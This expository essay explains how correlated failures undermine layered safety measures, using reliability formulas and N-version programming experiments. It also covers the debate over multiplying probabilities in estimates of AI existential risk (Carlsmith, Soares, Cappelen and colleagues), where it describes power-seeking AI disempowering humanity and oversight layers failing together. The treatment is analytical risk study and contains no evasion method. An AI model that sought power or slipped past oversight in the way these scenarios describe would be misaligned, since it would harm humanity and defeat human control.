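# How correlated failures affect the reliability of AI safety measures

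## What correlated failure is and how it changes the odds

Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Engineers have studied them for decades in power stations, aircraft and software. They matter for artificial intelligence because keeping an AI system safe takes many tasks, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, testing it before release, monitoring it afterwards and protecting it from theft. Different people, organisations and technical mechanisms carry out these tasks. If somebody could put reliable odds on each task, what would the odds be for the whole?

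The overall odds depend on the odds for each task, how many of the tasks have to go right, and whether they tend to go wrong together.

In a backup arrangement, which engineers call parallel, several safeguards protect against the same harm and only one has to work. A bicycle with two brakes is an example, since either brake will stop it. In an all-must-succeed arrangement, which engineers call series, every task has to go right, just as a chain holds only if every link does. Correlation has opposite effects in the two arrangements, so a conclusion about one can be badly wrong for the other.

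Two safeguards are independent when knowing that one has failed does not change the probability that the other fails. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) complain that early writers on fault-tolerant software described "independent" teams building "independent" programs in the hope that these would fail independently. Only the last use of the word has a formal definition, and keeping the teams apart does not guarantee that their programs will fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini judge that claims of independent failure are hard to justify and rarely if ever correct.

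Correlated failure matters particularly to AI developers because many of them rely on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that harm requires all of them to fail. The usual illustration is James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each barrier is a slice of cheese with holes in it and an accident happens when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version in which the holes open and close at random and line up by chance. That assumption matters because adding slices does little good if one event can open a hole at the same spot in every slice.

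Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it against misuse. They also give the two extreme cases for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, all ten fail together in 10% of cases, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer than the ten combined.

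### One shared cause, two arrangements

Real safeguards fall somewhere between those extremes, and a fairly modest shared cause is enough to make them much more likely to fail together than if they were independent. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time. That 10% is each safeguard's individual, or marginal, probability of failure, averaged over all circumstances. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

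Now let half of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause, say a flood, that strikes 5% of the time and knocks out all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the share of a component's failures that also take down its backups is the beta factor. In the other 95% of cases the safeguards fail independently. For each to keep its overall failure rate of 10%, its chance of failing in dry conditions must be 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. So the probability that all three fail is

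0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050,

about fifty times the figure for independent backups. Almost all of it is the flood. Three separate failures in dry weather contribute roughly 0.014 of a percentage point, and a fourth or fifth safeguard in the path of the same flood could only shave that sliver.

If all three have to succeed instead, the chance with independent failures is 0.9³, or 72.9%. With the flood as a shared cause, it rises to 0.95 × 0.947³, or about 80.8%.

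| | Independent failures | Half of failures from one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Backup arrangement: chance that all three fail | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| All-must-succeed arrangement: chance that all three succeed | 72.9% | 80.8% |

This happens because each safeguard fails as often as before, but the flood bunches the failures onto the same occasions. A plan that needs all three safeguards fails if any one of them does, so a second or third failure on the same occasion does no further harm, and more occasions pass with no failure. The effect grows with the number of tasks. With ten tasks of the same kind, the flood raises the chance that all succeed from 34.9% to 55.3%.

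The improvement exists only because the example holds each safeguard's chance of failure at 10%. If the flood were added to the existing causes of failure, each safeguard would fail 14.5% of the time, and the chance that all three succeed would drop from 72.9% to 69.3%.

### The general rule

For two safeguards A and B, one formula covers every case:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(A, B).

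Cov is the covariance, the gap between the true joint probability and the product. It is positive when the failures tend to coincide, zero when they are independent and negative when they tend to avoid each other. A little algebra gives the matching formula for success, with the very same covariance in it:

P(both succeed) = P(A succeeds) × P(B succeeds) + Cov(A, B).

For any two of the three flood-prone safeguards, the covariance is about 0.043. It raises the chance that both succeed from 81% to 85.3%, and the chance that both fail from 1% to 5.3%. The same 4.3 percentage points change the first probability only slightly but make the second about five times as large. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore much more dangerous for backups, where the aim is to reach a very small failure probability by multiplying larger ones. Littlewood and Strigini apply the formula to a pair of programs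 that watch a network for intruders, and note that in some software experiments the covariance was much larger than the product of the two failure probabilities.

With three or more parts, the direction of the error stays the same if the parts are "associated". *STK3405*, a set of University of Oslo lecture notes by Huseby and Dahl, states that wrongly assuming independence then underestimates the reliability of a series system and overestimates that of a parallel one. The notion of association comes from *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a research note from Boeing's laboratories by Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966). If 1 represents a working part and 0 a failed one, the parts are associated when Cov(F, G) ≥ 0 for every pair of functions F and G of those numbers that never decrease when a part goes from failed to working.

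For two parts, this condition means that the covariance of their failures is zero or more. For three, checking each pair is not enough. For example, three safeguards could each fail half the time, with the third failing only when exactly one of the other two fails, and always then. Any two of them are independent, but the three never all fail together, even though the product of their failure rates is one in eight.

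If the parts are associated, the events "part one works" and "all the remaining parts work" cannot have negative covariance, because improving a part never makes either event less likely. The chance that everything works is therefore at least the chance that part one works times the chance that the rest all work. Repeating this step for part two, part three, and so on shows that the chance that everything works is at least the product of each part's chance of working. By the same argument, the chance that everything fails is at least the product of each part's chance of failing.

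Most real systems mix the two arrangements, and Huseby and Dahl conclude that for these systems the direction of the error cannot be known in advance. In a group of three parts where at least two must work, for example, correlation can lower or raise reliability. If each part works 90% of the time, the group works 97.2% of the time when the parts are independent, but only 90% when they always work or fail together. If each part works 40% of the time, the group works 35.2% of the time when the parts are independent and 40% when they are perfectly correlated.

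Even when nobody knows how the safeguards' failures depend on each other, mathematical limits called the Fréchet bounds still apply. The chance that all the safeguards fail cannot exceed the failure rate of the best one, and it can be zero if the failure rates are low enough. For three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all fail is between 0 and 10%. The chance that all succeed is between 70%, if no two failures ever coincide, and 90%, if they always do. Assuming independence gives a nearly worst-case estimate of the chance that all succeed (72.9%) but a nearly best-case estimate of the chance that all fail (0.1%).

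The covariance can also be negative, which means the safeguards fail together less often than independent ones would. Designers try to reduce the covariance through diversity, which means building safeguards by different methods, people or principles so that they fail in different conditions. Ideally, each of two safeguards is strong exactly where the other is weak. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) show that this is possible in theory when two teams must use different methods, because what is hard under one method may be easy under the other, but they doubt that anyone could justify assuming it for a real system.

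### Odds that take competence for granted

If one incompetent institution is responsible for every task, they are less likely to all go well than if a competent institution were responsible. This seems to contradict the rule for all-must-succeed tasks, but the rule makes a different comparison.

Suppose that three tasks must all succeed, and that each succeeds with probability 0.9 if the institution is competent and 0.5 if it is not. The chance that it is competent is 0.6. An analyst who takes competence for granted writes down 0.9 three times and multiplies to get 0.729. The true chance is

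0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.487,

which is far lower. But 0.9 was never the individual probability of success. Averaged over both kinds of institution, that probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and 0.74³ is 0.405. The true chance is above that product, as the rule requires.

The analyst has made two mistakes that partly cancel. Using 0.9 instead of 0.74 made the answer too high, and ignoring the correlation made it too low. To see the correlation, suppose the tasks come one after another. The first succeeds with probability 0.74. Its success is evidence of competence, which raises the chance of success on the second task to about 0.79, and a second success raises the chance for the third to about 0.83. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the same answer of about 0.49. A failure on the first task would have cut the chance for the second to 0.59.

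With backups, both mistakes make failure look less likely than it is. If the same three tasks were safeguards, any one of which was enough, the analyst who assumes competence would expect all three to fail 0.1% of the time. Correcting the individual failure rate to 26% raises that to 1.8%, and allowing for the correlation raises it to 5.1%.

Anyone deciding whether to multiply these probabilities should first ask what each one assumes. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes a similar point about scientific risk assessments, whose probability for a hazard holds only if their main argument is correct. Someone who estimates the odds of good safety testing may be tacitly assuming that serious people are in charge. People disagree about whether humanity's general competence is a shared variable of this kind.

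### Five sources of correlation

Correlation has several sources, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

The simplest reason for failures to be correlated is a shared cause. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run off one power supply. A shared cause can also make failures more likely without making them certain. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) considers an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough. If one fails to start, conditions may be hard on pumps of this type, so the other is more likely to fail too. If a single pump fails with probability p, the chance that both fail lies between p² and p, and it moves towards p as conditions vary more in how hard they are on pumps.

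Like shared surroundings, shared difficulty can correlate failures. Some inputs or situations are hard for everyone, so separate workers fail on the same ones even if they never meet. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented and rather extreme example of five inputs. One arrives 99% of the time and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and programmers get them wrong with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs overall. Multiplying that rate by itself gives about 0.0034% as the chance that two programs fail together, but in the example they do so on 0.37% of inputs, some 110 times more often. On any given input, the two programs fail independently, so all of the correlation comes from the inputs being unequally hard.

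A shared assumption is harder to notice, because the case may not look hard to anyone and nobody checks a false belief that everyone holds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a version of this in software development that AI handles from end to end. If models with the same blind spots write, defend and test the code, the writer introduces a flaw, the defender misses it and the tester never covers it. The three stages then provide little more protection against that flaw than one would.

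Failures can also trigger one another. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* traces this idea to Heinrich's domino model of the 1930s, in which an accident is a row of five falling dominoes. Unlike a flood, triggering usually adds failures instead of regrouping them. Suppose three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing unprompted, and any failure brings down the other two. The chance that all three succeed is still 72.9%, so a plan that needs all three to succeed gains nothing. But each safeguard's failure rate rises to 27.1%, and so does the chance that all three fail, which makes three such backups less reliable than one safeguard alone.

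The last source is an adversary. Random holes rarely line up, but an attacker can probe each layer and choose a path through all of them. OscarD argues that no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs will stop a state's hackers, and that one very strong layer would be better. That seems right when the same skill defeats every layer, but OscarD allows that even weak layers can make an attack usefully harder if they demand different skills. Probability still applies because, as Littlewood and Strigini argue, the defender does not know who will attack or how.

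One example is the internet's root name servers, the machines at the top of its address system. There are thirteen, and the design needs only one to keep working. Fires and floods at separate sites are close to independent, so the backups protect very well against them. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server faces thirteen times the work of attacking one, but an attacker who finds a defect common to all of them faces hardly more work than for one. If corrupting a single server is enough to subvert the rest, the servers no longer act as backups. Every one of them must then stay secure, and each extra server gives the attacker another way in.

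## The dispute over multiplying humanity's odds of surviving AI

The idea that one level of competence lies behind many separate tasks matters a great deal in a debate about existential risk, the risk of an event that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Several writers have estimated this risk for AI by splitting the future into steps, putting odds on each step and multiplying. Their answers range from under 3% to 77%. They disagree mostly about AI itself, but part of the gap comes from which outcome they split into steps and whether their odds for later steps take the earlier ones into account.

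### Six premises that lead to catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the best-known of these calculations in April 2021 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report addresses the worry that AI systems with the wrong goals would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith presented the argument again in a talk at Harvard in March 2022. In his argument, catastrophe by 2070 requires six premises to be true, and the probability he gives each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true.

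| Premise | Probability, given the ones above |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would serve those plans | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
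| The failures grow until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5.1%. This kind of catastrophe requires every premise to hold, so the failure of any one is enough to prevent it. The premises are therefore an all-must-succeed arrangement for the catastrophe and a backup arrangement for humanity.

By the time of the talk, Carlsmith had become more worried, especially about the second to fifth premises, and put the overall probability above 10%. He did not consider this figure robust. In some moods his estimate was 40% or higher, and in others it was quite low. Estimates from reviewers of his report ranged from almost nothing to 70% or 80%.

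Companies now compete openly to build AI agents, so a reader in 2026 might assign the first two premises a probability of 100%. The overall probability then rises to 9.9% if the other four numbers stay the same, but seeing the early premises come true can change the odds on the later ones.

### When multiplying is exact

Carlsmith's method relies on the chain rule of probability. For four events it is

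P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C),

where the upright bar means "given that". The rule follows from the definition of a conditional probability, P(B | A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A). If each conditional probability on the right is written out as a fraction, every denominator cancels against the term before it, and only P(A and B and C and D) remains.

Multiplying conditional probabilities does not require the events to be independent. If the events are correlated, the conditional probabilities already account for it, as they did for the institution whose early successes raised the odds on its later tasks. One reader who replied to *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue about pessimism over AI, joked about people who now think the chain rule is false.

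The product of the conditional probabilities is right if each of them is right. People implicitly assume independence when they estimate the later probabilities without really imagining that the earlier events have happened.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people usually fail to imagine this properly. In a Facebook post from early 2016, he described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability and multiply them into a small number. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of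 passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in this kind of reasoning. First, people use unconditional probabilities, or they try to condition on earlier stages but change their minds far too little, because supposing that Trump has won four stages is much less of a shock than watching it happen. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by adding stages. To match the market in March, a forecaster had to give roughly 90% for one of the two remaining stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident without the market.

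The dialogue illustrates the effect with a claim whose true probability is 90%, split into 24 parts that must all be true. A respondent who gives each part a confident-sounding 95% and multiplies the results ends up at 29%. To reach 90%, the respondent would have to give each part 99.6%.

It is unclear how common the mistake is. Silver's forecast is a single case, which Yudkowsky picked after it had gone wrong, and even *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page on the idea, says that a low early estimate for Trump may have been reasonable. Yudkowsky also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman, who also wrote a post called *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), replied that all his probabilities were conditional and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A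 participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

A commenter on the exchange nevertheless found a plausible gap in Kaufman's estimate, which gave a person about a 3% chance of being successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Someone filling in about thirty probabilities one after another can easily miss such a connection.

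### Soares's 77%

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. He gave an 85% chance that the dangerous systems would become possible by 2070, a 95% chance that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use, and a 95% chance that the unsafe ones would then disempower humanity. Multiplying these gives 77%.

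Soares and Carlsmith differ mostly in their views of the world. Soares expects alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that are safe for people, to be too hard to solve in the short time between the first sufficiently capable system and the moment somebody uses one recklessly, though he does not expect it to be the hardest technical problem so far. He also expects the people in charge to handle the situation badly, and cites the global response to the coronavirus.

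Soares also objects to the form of the argument. He argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near 50%, so n premises push the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. When he put quick numbers on all six premises himself, he got 69%, eight points lower than with three, although both lists are meant to describe the same catastrophe. One person's rough guesses are weak evidence, but the difference was in the direction he had predicted.

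Carlsmith had also tried a positive wording, in which humanity survives if any one of several things goes well. Soares replied that this changes nothing, because a list of alternatives raises the estimate just as a list of requirements lowers it. Six alternatives at 50% each give a 63 in 64 chance of survival. A fairer test would be to write survival as a list of requirements too. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is good at it (60%). Together these give a 22.5% chance of survival.

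Lifland makes a similar objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He says Carlsmith asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, but could have asked whether it reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith replied in notes that appear alongside Soares's comments, and several of his replies are good. He points out that some claims do require many things to be true. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it makes sense to split the prediction into parts and multiply the probabilities. The skill is in splitting a claim into parts that are really distinct. Carlsmith thinks his claim has at least three, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. He thinks a reasonable person can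 doubt each of these for largely separate reasons.

He also pointed out that the 22.5% holds only if humanity needs all three items on the list, which is far from certain. A research community that is not very competent might still solve an easy problem. If humanity has even a 20% chance of surviving when at least one item is missing, its overall chance rises from 22.5% to 38%.

Carlsmith partly conceded the point about correlation. If one factor drives several premises, he wrote, a good argument should make that factor its own premise. He suggested a sudden jump in AI capabilities, general civilisational incompetence, and Yudkowsky being right about AI as possible factors. He was also considering raising the probability of the fifth premise, because AI is more likely to take over entirely in a world where it has done a trillion dollars of damage. But he doubted that all the premises are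 correlated, since the technical difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond.

He also doubted that incompetence always makes things worse. Public suspicion of new technology and heavy regulation after small accidents, as with nuclear power, could slow dangerous AI even if they are clumsy. If so, incompetence can weaken one safeguard while strengthening another.

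Carlsmith himself raised the worry about method in his 2022 talk. He said that the number of premises is somewhat arbitrary, and that someone unwilling to be confident about any of them will get a lower answer as more are added. Yudkowsky still criticized the original estimate in 2025. In a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, he called it a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate" that gave only an 80% chance of anyone trying to build agentic AI. Another participant pointed out that the 80% was the probability of strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The same participant still thought the report suffered from the fallacy, because AI could take over even without those incentives.

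### Competence as the shared variable

In July 2022 Soares argued at more length that humanity will survive only if many separate things all go right in the technical work, in the teams that build AI and in coordination between countries. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

He then raised the obvious objection that, having accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy, he seemed to be committing it in reverse by multiplying the chances of many successes that are probably correlated. In *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a character puts this objection to a pessimist. By the pessimist's logic, she says, nobody could build a program that makes pictures people enjoy, since it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right. Such programs do exist, because these were not separate problems.

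Soares agreed that the successes are correlated and attributed the correlation to humanity's general competence. Solving one problem is evidence that humanity can solve the others, so its chance of survival is higher than the product of its separate chances of solving each problem. The estimate cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he adds.

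An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity is highly competent, in which case it solves each of ten problems with probability 0.99. Otherwise it solves each with probability 0.3. The individual probability of solving any one problem is then 33%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.002%. The true chance that humanity solves all ten is

0.05 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.045,

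or 4.5%, more than two thousand times the product. Ten further problems would lower it only to 4.1%. Nearly all of the hope lies in the 5% chance of competence, and the length of the list hardly matters.

Soares stays pessimistic because he thinks that chance is small. His evidence is mainly the American government's response to COVID-19, when it blocked private testing and seized protective equipment that states had bought. He writes that he would lose confidence in his pessimism if humanity were about to become much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. He has also noticed that technical researchers tend to know that the technical work is in a bad state but think the policy work is under control, while policy people tend to think the opposite, so each group counts on a backup that the other knows is weak.

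One country's response to one pandemic is weak evidence about a whole civilisation. Researchers can study ordinary organisations to see whether doing one task well predicts doing others well. Soares also concedes that his requirements can partly serve as backups for one another, since a good enough technical solution might make global coordination unnecessary.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith and Soares as examples of the two kinds of model. It adds that both kinds are simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

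The difference between the two kinds of model's results depends on the correlation. Suppose there are three tasks and humanity has a 50% chance of getting each one right. In the middle column below, humanity has a 50% chance of being competent, and its chance of getting each task right is 80% if it is competent and 20% if not.

| | Independent | Shared competence | Always succeed or fail together |
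|---|---|---|---|
| All three go right | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |
| Some go right, some wrong | 75% | 48% | 0% |
| All three go wrong | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |
| Chance of ruin if all three are needed | 87.5% | 74% | 50% |
| Chance of ruin if one is enough | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |

An optimist and a pessimist who agree on humanity's odds of succeeding at each task can therefore be 75 percentage points apart on its odds of survival, only because they disagree about what happens when humanity gets some tasks right and others wrong. The more the tasks depend on shared competence, the rarer those mixed outcomes are and the closer the two estimates come. For someone who believes in a strong general competence factor, what happens in mixed outcomes matters less than how competent humanity is.

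### Four layers, any one of which is enough

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Under a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes extremely powerful. Under a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, and in the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy it. The paper treats these as backups for one another, like stacked slices of Swiss cheese, so humanity is doomed only if all four fail.

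Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of doom by multiplying together the chance that each layer fails given that the ones before it have failed. They repeat the calculation for several imaginary people with different opinions.

| | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
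| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's or Soares's. They cover a few thousand years instead of the decades to 2070, and their definition of doom includes futures in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

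Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it takes unreasonable confidence to dismiss the risk. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of success must still give alignment and oversight together at least 75% to keep the chance of doom at or below 5%. The method is also sensitive to the estimate for each layer. The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their chances of failure at each layer differ only by a factor of nine. The paper makes one slip, giving a range of 24% to 81% for the chance of doom when each layer has a 5% to 25% chance of success. The lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.316.

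The moderate optimist's row deserves a closer look. It has a 50% chance of failure at every layer, even after the earlier layers have failed. Suppose instead that each failure makes the next one likelier, so that the chances of failure are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Doom is then

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168,

or 16.8%, nearly three times as high. These numbers are compatible with every layer still failing half the time when considered on its own. A moderate optimist who thinks of each layer separately, decides that it is a coin toss and writes down 50% four times could arrive at 6.25% without noticing the difference.

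There is good reason to expect some of this correlation. The paper's main argument against a ban is that developers are in a race that none of them can stop alone. If the race makes a ban fail, it will probably also leave less time for alignment and tempt companies to cut back on oversight.

Cappelen and colleagues are not clear about whether the failures are independent. They write that the challenges facing each survival story are "structurally independent" of the challenges facing the others, yet they calculate with conditional probabilities, which are useful because the failures may not be independent. The two positions are compatible. The argument that a ban would fail differs from the argument that alignment would fail, but both failures could still tend to occur in the same futures. However, they hardly discuss how much the failure of one layer should change the odds on the next, and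 three of their five imaginary people give the same number at every layer.

The paper does describe one case where the correlation would be negative. In it, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the technology had failed in 2030, the disaster might have led to a ban. If each failure made the next less likely in this way, with chances of failure of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, for example, the probability of doom would be only 1.2%.

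### Upper and lower bounds

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, replied to the paper in a commentary. He argues that a list of ways to survive will probably leave some out, so a risk estimate based on it is an upper bound. An estimate based on a list of ways to be destroyed is a lower bound for the same reason. He recommends making both estimates and checking that the second is lower than the first. He thinks the paper neglects one scenario, in which many superhuman AI systems keep one another from taking over. Adding a category for "everything else" would not fix an incomplete list, since nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they have not thought of.

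In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the point in principle and are willing to add the world of many AIs as a fifth story. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They argue by analogy that if you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, the real reason will rarely be one you left out.

Calling these figures bounds assumes that the conditional probabilities are right. If failures tend to occur together and people don't adjust the conditional probabilities enough to reflect this, Carlsmith's method gives too low a probability of catastrophe. Leaving out routes to catastrophe also makes the result too low, so his 5% can still serve as a lower bound, given his other assumptions. With the survival layers, adjusting too little also makes doom look too unlikely, but leaving out layers makes it look too likely. The moderate optimist's 6.25%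 may therefore not be an upper bound.

The same problem came up in a recent argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI. The estimate has five stages, and humanity is safe if any one of them goes well. The blogger gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them, a 70% chance that better methods work if ordinary training fails, a 60% chance that people shut the systems down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that the systems could not defeat humanity.

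Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in early 2026 that this was the multiple-stage fallacy again. The blogger had expected the charge and said that each number was explicitly conditional on the failure of the earlier stages. Harms answered that calling the numbers conditional does not make them so. He objected in particular to the blogger's use of an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general impression of how uncertain such things are. By the same method, someone could split the next century into years, give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, and arrive at a 63% chance that it kills everyone.

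In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, TFD describes a related way to inflate a risk, which is to list many separate routes to an outcome, slightly overestimate the probability of each and add them up. In practice, people rarely do the sum and just call the case for the outcome "disjunctive", meaning that any of several routes would lead to it.

The numbers don't show whether the blogger really conditioned, but the two 70% figures are suspicious. If ordinary training has failed to align AI, then alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, and better methods should look less promising. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 40% doubles the total to 5.2%. If the failure of ordinary training also lowers the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 40%, the total reaches 7.8%.

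Harms also complains that the five stages leave out some dangers, such as people deliberately using AI to do terrible harm. The blogger had estimated that danger separately at 8%, about three times the figure for all five stages together.

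## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

Carlsmith, Soares and their critics had to guess how much one failure should change the odds of the next. Researchers can measure this for computer programs by asking many people to write the same program independently, running all the programs on the same inputs and counting how often several fail at once.

Whether independently written programs fail on the same inputs matters to engineers because of N-version programming, a method that Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s. N teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and the system follows the majority. With three programs, at least two have to be right, so the requirement is stricter than in a backup arrangement, where one is enough, and looser than in an arrangement where all must succeed. If each program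 fails on one input in a thousand and they fail independently, a majority of the three fails on about three inputs in a million.

By the mid-1980s, engineers already relied on simpler forms of multi-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned the signals red when two programs gave different results. Such a pair works as a backup because one correct program is enough to prevent harm. Some advocates thought the method would let companies test each program less, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

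### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson suspected that people who work separately still make the same mistakes. They had students each write a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, a small but realistic task from an aerospace company. The program checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and returns 241 true-or-false values for each input.

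Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program in Pascal. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, which were different for each program because a common test might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a real system would take about twenty years to encounter a million radar events as unusual as these.

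Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. The worst program failed 9,656 times.

To see how many joint failures independence would produce, let p₁ to p₂₇ be the programs' failure rates. The chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If the programs fail independently, the chance P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of 27 products, each multiplying one program's chance of failing by the other programs' chances of working. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails. Over a million inputs, this comes to about 127 joint failures, according to a 2026 blog post, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, but the true number was 1,255.

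Knight and Leveson calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the observed count and the count expected if the programs failed independently. They would have rejected independence at any score above 2.33, and the score was 100.51. There were 551 inputs on which exactly two of the 27 programs failed, 343 on which three failed, and two on which eight failed.

The correlation would, however, have slightly helped a system that needed all 27 programs to be right. At least one program failed on about 16,500 inputs. If the programs had failed just as often but independently, at least one would have failed on about 18,800.

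One of the shared mistakes was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by taking one point as the corner of an angle and measuring the angle between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case, in which the corner lies between the other two points. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

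Four students made another mistake in common, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, yet it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. So a shared mistake does not have to cause many shared failures. Knight and Leveson also later found that many of the shared failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the programs.

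In their early analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom cannot explain the faults. Even the programmer who knew most about this kind of system, and had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

### The critics and the reply

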